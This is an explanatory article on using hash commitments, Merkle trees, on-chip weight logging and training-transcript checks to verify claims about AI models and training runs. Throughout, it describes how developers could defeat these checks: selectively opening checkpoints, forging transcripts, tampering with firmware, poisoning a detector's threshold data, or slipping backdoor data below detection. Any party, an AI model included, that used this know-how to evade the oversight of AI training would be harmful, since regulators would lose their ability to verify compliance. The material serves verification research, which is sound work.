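# Cryptographic commitment schemes for verifiable claims about AI models

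## What a cryptographic commitment is and what it proves about a model

A cryptographic commitment scheme lets one party fix a value, keep it secret, and reveal it later so that others can check it has not changed. Manuel Blum seems to have coined the term while working on how two people could toss a coin by telephone. Alice calls heads or tails but sends Bob only a commitment to her call. Bob tosses the coin and reports the result, and Alice then opens the commitment to reveal her call. Bob cannot read her call before he reports the result, and Alice cannot change it after she hears him. Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau gave what may be the first formal treatment in 1988.

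The developer of an AI model is in roughly the same position as Alice. Its main secret is the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. Outsiders would like to check some of its statements about the model, such as that it ran a safety test on this exact model, or that the training data left out a certain collection of books. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) calls such statements verifiable claims if they are falsifiable and if evidence and arguments can bear on how likely they are to be true. A commitment can supply part of the evidence. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes a provider that publishes a commitment to its weights or training set, and later either opens it to a regulator or gives customers a proof that refers to it.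 The commitment fixes which weights or data the provider's claim is about, but doesn't show that the claim is true.

### Committing and opening

The simplest construction needs only a hash function, H. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any length into a digest of 32 bytes, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same digest. In the commit phase the prover, the party making the claim, picks a long random number, the nonce, and publishes

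com = H(message, nonce)

In the open phase the prover hands over the message and the nonce. The verifier hashes them again and compares the result with com.

A sound scheme has two properties, hiding and binding. Hiding means that com reveals nothing about the message, so even a verifier who chose two candidate messages and knows that com belongs to one of them can only guess which. Binding means that the prover cannot feasibly open com to a different message. No scheme can have both properties perfectly, because a verifier with unlimited computing power could try every message with every nonce. If only one message could produce com, the search would find it and hiding would fail. If several could, a prover with the same power could find them too, and binding would fail. The hash construction provides both properties against opponents with realistic computing power. Different inputs with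 the same digest must exist, since there are twice as many 257-bit strings as 256-bit digests, an example that Balan and colleagues use. The verifier is still protected because nobody knows how to find such a pair.

The comma in the formula stands for a clear boundary between the message and the nonce. If the prover concatenates them without one, a score of 87.4 followed by a nonce that begins with 1 gives the same string as a score of 87.41 followed by the rest of that nonce, so the prover could open com to either score. Fixing the nonce's length removes this ambiguity.

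The nonce provides the hiding property. Suppose a developer wants to commit to its model's benchmark score, a percentage with one decimal place, before a rival announces its own. There are 1,001 possible scores, from 0.0 to 100.0. If the developer publishes a hash of the score alone, anyone with a laptop can hash all 1,001 candidates in well under a second and see which digest matches. With a secret random nonce of 256 bits, the same search would have to cover 1,001 × 2^256 combinations. The developer needs a fresh nonce for each commitment, because opening a commitment reveals its nonce, and the score in any other commitment with that nonce is then as easy to guess as if it had been hashed alone.

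A bare hash of model weights hides their contents well enough, because nobody will guess a secret file of many gigabytes. But if other people already have the file, the hash doesn't hide which file it is. Suppose a company sells access to a freely downloadable model under a new name and publishes the bare hash of its weights. Anyone who has downloaded the model can compute the same hash and recognise it. An auditor would find this useful, though the company might not want it.

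### A ledger of software flaws

Anthropic (2026) provides a large public example of commitments to what a model found. The company uses its Claude models to search open-source software for security flaws. It withholds the details of each finding to give the software's maintainers time to make repairs, and publishes a hash of those details in the meantime. On 2 November 2026, its public ledger held 7,349 of these hashes, each a SHA-3-512 digest.

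Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each digest is the hash of a text document about a software flaw. The document gives the project, the location in the code, the time of discovery, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the severity ratings, and the SHA-256 hash of the file that demonstrates it. The ledger shows only the digest and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainers, and then it also shows the severity ratings. Anthropic publishes the document when the disclosure window closes, so anyone can hash it and compare the result with the digest in the ledger.

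The instructions specify the document's exact form, including the order of the fields and the absence of spaces, because one extra space would produce an unrelated digest. The fields do not include a nonce, so hiding depends on how hard it is to guess the exact text of a technical report. That is normally very hard, but it would not be for an entry that held little more than a severity rating. The hash does not show whether a flaw is real. Anthropic relies on human reviewers for that. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent. Anthropic warns that another 3,225, which it reported directly to maintainers, may include false positives.

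### Committing to a model of 140 GB

Opening a plain hash means handing over the whole file. For a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) at 2 bytes each, that is 140 GB, and a verifier may want to look at only a small part. A Merkle tree lets the developer open just that part. The developer cuts the file into about 133,500 blocks of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes) and hashes each block. It then joins the digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until one digest remains, called the root. The 32-byte root commits the developer to the whole file.

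To open one block, the developer sends the block and its sibling hashes, which are the digest paired with it in the first round, the digest paired with that result in the next round, and so on up to the root. Seventeen rounds would cover 131,072 blocks, slightly too few, so the tree has 18 levels and the opening contains 18 sibling hashes of 32 bytes each, or 576 bytes in total. The verifier hashes the block, combines the digest with each sibling in turn, and checks that the final result equals the root. To substitute a different block, a developer would have to find two inputs with the same digest somewhere along the path. If the blocks hold short, guessable records instead of weights, each block needs its own nonce, because every opening also reveals hashes of material meant to stay secret.

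Opening blocks at random is likely to reveal widespread faults but will probably miss rare ones. If 1 per cent of the blocks in a committed data set break a rule, a verifier who opens 300 of them has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. If only one of 133,500 blocks breaks the rule, the chance of finding it is about 0.2 per cent.

A root also identifies an exact file, so two versions of the same model can have different roots. Companies often re-quantise a model before deploying it, rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8 or 4 so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. At 4 bits, the same 70 billion parameters occupy about 35 GB. The rounded copy may answer nearly every question as the original does, but its bytes are different, so its root is different too. Comparing the two roots can't show that the files are related, because changing one weight alters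 the root as thoroughly as training a new model from scratch.

Balan and colleagues describe the same weakness in C2PA, an industry standard for recording the origin of images and other media. C2PA links a record to a file with a hash, which no longer matches if the file changes format, or with a fingerprint or invisible watermark, which can survive the change. Re-quantising a model also changes its hash, so a developer that serves a re-quantised copy has to commit to that copy too and show how it was made from the original, for instance by letting an auditor rerun the conversion.

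### Checking a value that stays secret

Opening a commitment reveals the opened data to the verifier. A zero-knowledge proof instead convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Balan and colleagues give three requirements: an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement (completeness), no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false one (soundness), and the exchange reveals only that the statement is true (zero knowledge). Some systems offer soundness only against provers with limited computing power. In a non-interactive version, the prover writes the proof once and any number of customers can check it. A commitment fixes which secret data the proof is about. For example, a developer might prove that it knows weights and a nonce that hash to the published com, and that these weights turn a given input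 into a given output. Without com in the statement, the developer could use any weights that produce the output. Later designs use this to connect a model's outputs, or an audit, to one committed set of weights.

Remote attestation uses hardware to address a similar question. As Brundage and colleagues explain, the verifier starts from a "root of trust", for example a secret key in an isolated part of a machine's memory. The root of trust signs a measurement of the system, and the remote verifier checks the signature. The measurement can be a hash of the software or model file the machine has loaded, in which case the verifier can compare it with a published commitment. This is far less work than a zero-knowledge proof of the whole computation, but the verifier has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's resistance to tampering, and researchers have in some cases broken such protections.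 Proposals for chips that log hashes of a model's weights are based on the same idea.

### Who committed, when, and to how many things

A commitment does not identify who made it or when. Anyone can copy com and present it as their own, though they could not open it if asked. A digital signature establishes authorship. The signer applies a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Under the usual security standard, an attacker who has collected signatures on messages of their choice still cannot forge one on a new message. However, a signature does not hide the message or show when the signer signed it.

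A timestamp is evidence that a value existed by a certain moment, and it is only as reliable as whoever vouches for it. The dates in Anthropic's ledger come from the company's own records, and Anthropic states that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Outsiders can supply better evidence. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) told a public security mailing list on 23 May that the new page was online and quoted its count from the day before, 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities. The list's archive is independent evidence that the page existed by then. Similarly, anyone who saves a copy of the ledger on a given day can vouch that each hash in it existed by that day.

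Even with a signature and a reliable date, a developer can mislead people without breaking either hiding or binding. It can make many commitments and open only the one that suits it, which is called selective opening. For example, it could commit in advance to all 1,001 possible benchmark scores, each with its own nonce, and open the correct one after the test. For AI, the more important case is committing to checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. A developer could commit to ten checkpoints, test them all, and open only the best. If the ten are equally good and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will be about 1.5 points above the true level on average, and the opening will still be valid.

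The remedy is a public log that developers can add entries to but nobody can remove them from, with one registered commitment per claim. A developer registers a single com as "the model that we will submit to this test". Anyone can then see whether the developer has registered other commitments for the same claim or left one unopened. The log's operator stores the entries in a Merkle tree and periodically publishes its root, along with a few hashes that prove all earlier entries are still in place. Outsiders have to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could otherwise show different logs to different people.

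Registering a commitment helps only if the developer does it before they can know the test result, for instance because the examiner withholds the questions until com is in the log. Otherwise, the developer can test ten checkpoints in private and register only the best one, and the log will show no sign of the other tests.

Anthropic's ledger follows some of these rules. Anthropic says that it never removes a hash and that withdrawn entries keep their hashes and dates. The company's total of reported findings was lower in November 2026 than in October because many had turned out to be duplicates of one another. The duplicate entries stayed in the ledger, labeled as duplicates. But Anthropic runs the ledger itself, so outsiders need their own copies to check that nothing has disappeared.

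### Audit trails and narrow claims

The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues surveys ways for AI developers to support their claims, but it contains no cryptographic commitment scheme. The closest it comes is referring to Verifiable Data Audit, a project for making logs of data use trustworthy, and mentioning binary transparency in an appendix. Binary transparency is the practice of keeping public records of software releases so that people can check that they are running the same program as everyone else.

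The paper explains where such evidence would fit, using safety engineering's division into claims, evidence, and the arguments that link evidence to a claim. In those terms a commitment is evidence, and the argument is usually the weaker part. A developer that opens com to a file of test results shows that it had the file when it published com. Showing that the model passed takes a further argument about who ran the test and what they ran it on.

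Brundage and colleagues also recommend audit trails, which are traceable logs of the steps in operating a system and possibly in designing and testing it. They observe that commercial aircraft carry flight recorders, while AI has no comparable standard. They list tamperproofing among the things a designer of such logs must consider. Commitments are well suited to this, because a developer that publishes the Merkle root of its training log every day cannot secretly rewrite last month's entries.

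They ask industry and academia to build security features into specialised AI chips. In 2020 secure enclaves, isolated areas of a processor that protect the programs running inside them, existed only on general-purpose hardware. The slowdown there could be small. In one experiment they cite, training a small image-recognition network took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data inside an enclave, against 12.3 minutes outside. They suggest that security features in AI chips, combined with remote attestation, might one day guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip. They also propose precise accounting of computing power, which could help auditors look into private tests that a public log cannot show. An auditor who finds that a company has more computing power than it reported using on a project can ask what the rest was used for.

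They warn that narrow claims are easier to verify than general ones, but that general claims tend to matter more to society. For example, performance on one safety metric is easier to verify than overall safety. The claim "These are the weights we committed to in March" is very narrow, and a verifier can check it by computing one hash. They add that people may never check a claim even when they can. Anthropic's 7,349 hashes are useful as evidence only if somebody downloads the documents as they come out and hashes them.

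## Shavit's proposal: chips that log hashes of model weights

A public log of commitments contains only what developers choose to enter, so a developer that secretly trains a forbidden model can leave it out. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that the chips should make the entries instead. The design is meant to let a regulator or a rival government check rules on large training runs, such as a cap on computing power or a ban on certain training data, without seeing the developer's data or weights. It covers specialised data-centre chips, not personal computers. Shavit assumes that a developer would break a rule only if it could still appear to comply, and that it may have help from a government's hackers.

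### From the chip to the trusted cluster

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the weights into pieces called shards and put one on each chip. Training updates every shard at every step. At random moments, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, briefly halts the work to take a snapshot of the weights. It copies the shard to storage that the developer controls, hashes it, and records the hash in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and waits for a receipt before resuming work. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

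The hash commits the developer to the contents of one shard at one moment, while the weights stay with the developer. Alone, it is of little use to the verifier, who does not know the rest of the model or even how many shards it has. But a shard contains millions or billions of numbers, and the training run's data, settings and random seed determine them almost completely, so the snapshot can identify the run.

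The developer has to account for each snapshot with a training transcript, which records the run's settings, random seed, checkpoints and training data in the order it was used. At first the developer reports only hashes of these, which commit it to one account of the run without revealing the contents. It may also have to disclose how far apart successive checkpoints are, so that the verifier can choose which parts of the run to examine. Small runs need transcripts too, because the verifier cannot tell from a single shard how big a run it came from.

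Next, the verifier picks chips at random. An inspector goes to the data centre, or the developer removes the storage drives and ships the servers to a neutral site. Without seeing any weights or data, the inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads the logged hashes, and looks for signs of tampering. Each logged hash must match one that the developer has reported with a transcript.

The developer opens the transcript only inside a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust and that is disconnected from the outside world. The verifier supplies the hashes and the developer supplies the files. The cluster checks that they match, retrains short segments of the run, and compares the resulting weights with the snapshot. It has to compare the weights rather than their hashes and allow a small difference, because hardware noise makes repeated runs of the same training produce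 slightly different weights. The cluster can also test the final model or search a sample of the data for forbidden material. It reports whether the developer passed and keeps no files. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs for this step but judged them too inefficient for long training computations on models with billions of weights.

The scheme requires the developer to pause for snapshots, store checkpoints that may take up terabytes each, and use computing time on the trusted cluster. Shavit expects this overhead to grow in proportion to the developer's total computing, and notes that 1 per cent would be much easier to accept than 20 per cent.

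### Committing before training starts

Suppose a developer trains a model on a forbidden collection of attack code and wants to show the verifier a transcript full of harmless text. Once the chip has taken its snapshot, the developer knows exactly which weights the false transcript has to produce, and can search for harmless-looking data and settings that seem to produce them. Shavit assumes the developer may be willing to use more computing power on this forgery than on the original training.

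Precommitment is meant to stop the developer from searching for false training data that fits a snapshot already in the log. Before training starts, the developer hashes the data batches and settings, and the firmware logs that hash on the chip. The snapshot comes later in the same log, so the order is clear without an outside timestamp. To cheat, the developer would have to find false data that leads to a particular set of weights, and commit to it before those weights exist and without knowing when the firmware will take the snapshot. Because the commitment is binding, the developer cannot change the data afterwards.

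Committing to the training data in advance doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A model learning to program, for instance, writes some code, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted before it tries again. Its later attempts depend on weights that don't exist when training starts, so the developer can commit to the tasks and the scoring program at that point but not to the full training data. Logging a hash of each batch as soon as the model produces it might partly solve this problem. Shavit offers no solution and says only that the extension to reinforcement learning is not obvious.

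The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret until the developer has committed to a transcript, so a forgery that passes every published test could still fail an unpublished one. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

### How many chips to inspect

One snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, provided the transcript check works. The verifier therefore needs to inspect only enough chips to have a good chance of finding one. Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number, s, for each monitoring period:

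s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)

- p is the desired probability of detection.
- H is the size of the run in arithmetic operations (here it does not stand for a hash function).
- a is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the developer owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
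- Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period in days.

The fraction H / aTC is the share of the developer's chips that the run needs. The term with e is the probability that a chip used for a whole monitoring period has logged at least one snapshot.

Shavit calculates how many chips a verifier must inspect to catch a training run for several models, including a hypothetical one with 280 billion parameters, trained using the recipe of DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla. Training it takes 9.9 × 10^24 operations. An Nvidia H100 running at full speed can do 8.64 × 10^19 a day, so the run takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 3,819 chips for 30 days. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, that is 3.8 per cent of them. If each chip logs an average of 0.1 snapshots a day, it has a 95 per cent chance of logging at least one in 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.6 per cent chance of holding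 a snapshot from the run, and the verifier needs to inspect about 62 chips a month, or 760 a year, for a 90 per cent chance of catching it.

Shavit's table gives 771 a year, which comes from approximating ln(1 − x) as −x, a close match when x is small. The approximation also explains an odd entry in the same row, seven inspections a year for a developer with 1,000 chips. That developer could not finish the run in 30 days, and the exact formula would require the logarithm of a negative number.

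Larger training runs take fewer inspections to detect. With the same 100,000 chips, a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations requires 60 inspections a year, while one the size of GPT-3, at 3.14 × 10^23, requires about 24,300. Spreading a run over more chips for less time raises the chance of detection, and using fewer chips for longer lowers it by less than 5 per cent, because the verifier gets more rounds of inspection.

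A snapshot taken before the run reaches the legal limit does not prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. The formula therefore applies only to runs that exceed a limit of H operations by at least another H. A verifier that wants to catch smaller violations can set H at half the legal limit.

Shavit estimated that worldwide monitoring would require 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and training runs of about 10^25 operations. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Shavit treated all developers as one in this estimate, so that companies could not avoid detection by each contributing a few chips to a shared run.

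These figures date from 2023. Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. For a run of fixed size, the number of inspections rises almost in proportion to the number of chips, and faster chips increase it further. But the largest runs have grown too. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), their computing power doubles about every six months. The method remains better suited to runs near the frontier than to those just above a fixed threshold, such as the EU AI Act's 10^25 operations.

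### Tampering, missing chips and other workloads

The developer houses the chips and could replace their firmware with a version that logs nothing. Shavit proposes that chips run only firmware signed by their maker, and that makers sign only versions that log snapshots. Nvidia had already used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Chips would also have to refuse older firmware that lacks logging. Shavit accepts that an attacker with unlimited physical access can defeat these protections, and relies on inspectors to find the damage this causes. If the chipmaker colludes with the developer, the firmware may contain a hidden way to turn logging off. Open designs for the chip's security components would let outsiders look for one, but Shavit leaves attacks on the supply chain largely unsolved.

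Sampling also fails if the verifier does not know which chips exist. Shavit proposes a directory that records each chip's owners from the factory onward, with the last recorded owner responsible if the chip goes missing. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at the required level of precision, so registration would start at only a few sites. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of data-centre chips, many without the necessary security features. A developer could train on those, so the system can reliably detect only training runs above a certain size.

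Even on a registered chip, the firmware has to find the weights, which different training programs store in different parts of memory. The firmware could log the region that the developer says contains them, along with the compiled program, so that the verifier can later check the developer's claim against the source code. A more intrusive option is to let chips run only programs that a trusted server has examined and signed, much as Apple does with iPhone apps.

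Data-centre chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish this work from training. One possibility is to take snapshots of all the work and identify the training snapshots afterwards. Until someone finds a reliable method, some chips must be exempt, and Shavit would also like to exempt some chips used for teaching and small experiments. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the developer allows the verifier to monitor. Shavit hopes that verifiers can press developers to add more chips over time.

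Companies could start without any new hardware by publishing hashed transcripts of their large training runs. As Shavit points out, this would not show that they hadn't also trained other models. Evidence of that has to come from the chip directory and the inspections.

### Moving the log off the chip

Later designs keep much of Shavit's procedure but often move the monitoring to separate devices. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have data centres keep a register of what their chips did and have part of the declared work rerun in a data centre that all parties trust. The verifier then checks whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

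Baker and colleagues keep on-chip logging as one of six separate layers of verification. In their version, the chip signs certificates recording which code and data produced a model, and its firmware prevents the developer from deleting these certificates. They see an advantage in this because devices outside the chip can only infer what happens inside it. But they describe the security problems as severe and unsolved. A graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020, and researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

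Baker and colleagues therefore also examine devices that only do verification, which engineers can design for security without slowing the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one called flexHEG, a sealed enclosure that holds the AI chip and a "guarantee processor", which monitors the chip and signs claims about its work. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. FlexHEG could still take Shavit's snapshots, since Scher and Thiergart list saving copies of the chip's memory among the guarantee processor's possible tasks. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

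*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) moves the hashing further out, to the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Devices on the cables hash all traffic in both directions, and the developer stores the originals. The verifier can later challenge any hash, and the developer must then supply the original to a secure facility that replays the computation. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. The developer can monitor the line to the verifier to confirm that it carries only hashes, so the two sides need not trust the same processor.

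This design keeps Shavit's order of committing first and opening later, but it hashes messages instead of weights. Secret training could still happen inside the data centre, but the design is meant to stop the results from leaving unnoticed. It does not cover data centres that the verifier doesn't know about.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses electrical current instead of hashes. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and trained a detector to recognize permitted work. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use of a model, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a small model of 168 million parameters. The detector was also easy to corrupt. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set its alarm threshold,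 it missed all the hidden training in one test run and gave no warning. A current reading can show that a chip is probably training something, but it cannot identify the data or connect the run to a particular set of weights.

No chip on sale appears to log hashes of model weights as Shavit proposed. Ansari rates the scheme as "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. By comparison, Ansari considers physical inspection of data centres ready to use.

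Nvidia's chips can already sign statements about themselves. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier can learn from these statements, including the hardware model, the driver and firmware versions, and whether the firmware matches the company's reference values, but no item on the list concerns model weights. Fleet Intelligence, a newer Nvidia monitoring service, collects readings such as temperature and power use from customers who install it. It also checks daily that the firmware on Nvidia's newer chips is intact, which Shavit's design would need as well, but it takes no snapshots.

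Current policy is mainly about where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location tracking for advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling to China. The industry's trade association called its requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia representatives told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 1 December, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are. Such checks could help build the directory of chips that Shavit's inspectors would need, but they would not show what a chip has trained.

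## Checking that a committed training record is true

A hash shows that nobody has changed a training transcript since the developer committed to it, but not that the transcript was true to begin with. The most direct check is to repeat the whole run from the transcript. Shavit calls this unworkable, partly because it would cost as much as the original training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this routinely would need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Cheaper methods repeat only parts of the run or look for traces that real training leaves in the weights. Another method, which is far more expensive, has the developer prove every step cryptographically.

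### Repeating short stretches of training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) addresses ownership disputes. If a thief copies a finished model and claims to have trained it, only the real owner can produce checkpoints from the middle of training. The owner saves the weights every k steps, along with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch, and a hash of those examples. If the data are private, the owner reveals examples only when a verifier asks for them, and the hash prevents the owner from inventing examples that fit the saved weights.

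To check a segment, the stretch between two checkpoints, the verifier loads the first checkpoint and repeats the k updates. It then compares its result, W′, with the second recorded checkpoint, W, and accepts the segment if

d(W, W′) ≤ δ

Here d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and δ is a tolerance for hardware noise. AI chips do not always add numbers in the same order, and the order slightly changes the total because the chips round after each addition. These differences build up over a run. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, for 78,000 steps and then repeated the run with the same starting weights and data order. The two final models were 0.96 times as far apart as two models trained independently. When they restarted from the recorded weights at every step, the largest difference was about 0.001 on the same scale. Forcing the software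 to use deterministic operations reduced the full-run figure only to 0.57, and it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and slowed training.

A verifier therefore has to check short segments separately. Saving a checkpoint about once per epoch (one pass through the data), as many developers do anyway, kept the error well below the distance between independent models.

The verifier also tests whether the starting weights look random. Otherwise, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. ResNet-20's weights failed this test after an average of seven training steps. A developer that starts from an existing model has to supply a proof for that model too.

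Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record from the final weights would take at least as much computing as honest training. Other researchers soon challenged this, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) presented forgeries that worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computing of earlier ones. The main weakness was that the tolerance for noise also leaves room for false updates. Another was that a forger can influence which segments the verifier checks, because the original procedure retrains the largest updates in each epoch, on the theory that forgeries contain unusual jumps. Jia and colleagues had mentioned random selection, but their algorithm did not use it. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably robust check would need a better theory of how deep learning optimises its weights.

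Regulators have a harder problem than model owners. A thief gains nothing from a forgery that takes more compute than training the model, but a developer hiding a forbidden run may be willing to use more. Shavit's "proof of training transcript" therefore has to withstand any computationally feasible forgery, and it has to establish the training settings as well as the data. Choi and colleagues say that Shavit defined this problem but did not solve it.

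### The odds of finding a false segment

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false, the verifier picks n segments at random, and retraining always exposes a false one. The chance that the verifier misses them all is about

(1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the segments are false, a verifier who checks 300 segments will miss every false one about 5 per cent of the time. If one segment in 1,000 is false, a verifier who checks 50 will find no false segment about 95 per cent of the time, and would need about 3,000 checks to reduce that to 5 per cent.

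These odds depend on the number of segments the verifier checks, not their length, so shorter segments reduce the computation the verifier must repeat. Checking 300 segments out of 10,000 means repeating 3 per cent of the run. But the developer then has to store 10,000 checkpoints. For a model with 70 billion parameters, each checkpoint takes 140 GB, for a total of 1.4 million GB, and many training methods need further data to resume from a checkpoint. If the developer saves only enough checkpoints for 18 segments, checking three of them repeats a sixth of the run and still misses a single false segment five times out of six.

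The verifier must also choose the segments after the developer has committed to all the checkpoints. Otherwise, the developer could train honestly on the chosen segments and cheat on the rest.

### Looking for traces of the data

Choi and colleagues looked for tests cheap enough to run on every segment. They first restrict the developer's choices by deriving the run's random seed, s, from the data:

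s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

The d's are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public random-number generator turns s into the starting weights and the order of the examples, and changing one character in one document completely changes both. Like Shavit's precommitment, this forces the developer to fix the examples before it knows the weights, which is meant to stop it from designing false examples.

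The second tool relies on memorisation. Just after a language model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage better than comparable text it has never seen, but this advantage then fades. The verifier measures the advantage as the model's average error on unseen validation text minus its error on the passage. In an honest transcript, the advantage jumps at the first checkpoint after the segment that contains the passage. If the developer made up a checkpoint without training, the jump is missing.

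The main experiments used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. Choi and colleagues trained it for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then faked transcripts in several ways. When they joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of data from the earlier segments. Blending two real checkpoints to create false ones in between hid the jump, but the blends failed the memorisation test. The test could also detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the examples in a segment.

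The new tests, when run on 1 per cent of the data in each segment, used 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training, not counting any segments the verifier retrains. Models with up to 1 billion parameters showed the same memorisation effect, and it was stronger in the larger ones. It appeared weaker near the end of training, when each update changes the weights less.

The memorisation test cannot detect extra training data, because the verifier does not know which passages to try. When Choi and colleagues added computer code amounting to 5 per cent of one segment's data, retraining exposed it. The weights had also changed suspiciously far in that segment, so a verifier would know where to look. But they say their methods would miss a modest addition in a few segments. The methods therefore can't find a few copyrighted books, or the small amount of data needed to insert a backdoor,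 a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Like Shavit's precommitment, the method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the seed requires data that exist before training starts.

The verifier in this design sees the data and weights, although Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests in a trusted cluster. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run, which may be hard to obtain if the developer uses its own chips.

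### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a scheme that records every update and runs the replay on the trainer's own chips. The scheme is meant to let outsiders trust published research, for example a claim that a model did not train on the questions used to test it.

After each update, the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of vectors to produce a smaller matrix, called a projection, and hashes that, because storing all the weights would be too slow. The entry for an update contains hashes of the projections before and after it, the batch of data, and the optimiser state (the extra numbers the training method carries from one update to the next). The software signs each entry and includes the hash of the previous one, so removing an update later would break the chain.

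A projection discards information, so some changes to the weights will leave it the same. Liu and Sharma prove that any such change almost certainly has to alter many weights at once, so comparing a few randomly chosen weights is likely to expose it.

Once the entry for an update is fixed, a random draw decides whether to replay that update. In the experiments, the software replayed 1 per cent of updates. The verifier can then check the record on a single core of an ordinary processor. If 300 updates are false and a replay always exposes a false one, the chance that all 300 escape detection is about 5 per cent. A single false update escapes 99 per cent of the time. The trainer can't keep repeating the run until the draw misses every false update, because the verifier registers each attempt and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

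In tests on models with 100 million parameters, the system almost always detected added, removed and substituted data once the amount reached what earlier research had found was enough to poison a model. These tests spread the false data evenly over the run. Liu and Sharma also tried a targeted attack, in which the trainer completes an honest run and then alters the final weights. The attacker knew the projection and searched for changes that would affect the model's output on chosen passages without changing the projection or the model's ordinary behaviour. The check caught every altered model they report.

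For a model with 2.02 billion parameters split across two GPUs, recording took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Splitting the model helps because the software can copy data while the GPUs wait for each other.

To achieve this speed, Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot extract, alter or imitate the code that signs the entries. This code runs on the trainer's machine and is obfuscated, which means it is deliberately hard to read or modify, to hide its secret keys. A trainer who overcame this protection could sign a false record. Their security proof assumes a secure method of attestation, such as a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves cryptographically that a program ran correctly. They did not use such a method for the fast version.

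A verifier can also use the record to check whether a particular text was in the training data. The software does this by matching hashes of short runs of tokens, so it can find an exact copy of a test question but not a paraphrase.

### Committing before a random audit

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different case, where a customer pays a provider to fine-tune an existing model. The customer publishes hashes of the starting model and data, along with the settings and random seeds. After training, the provider posts Merkle roots of the final model and its checkpoints on a blockchain. Public randomness determines which training intervals a committee will replay only after the provider has posted these roots.

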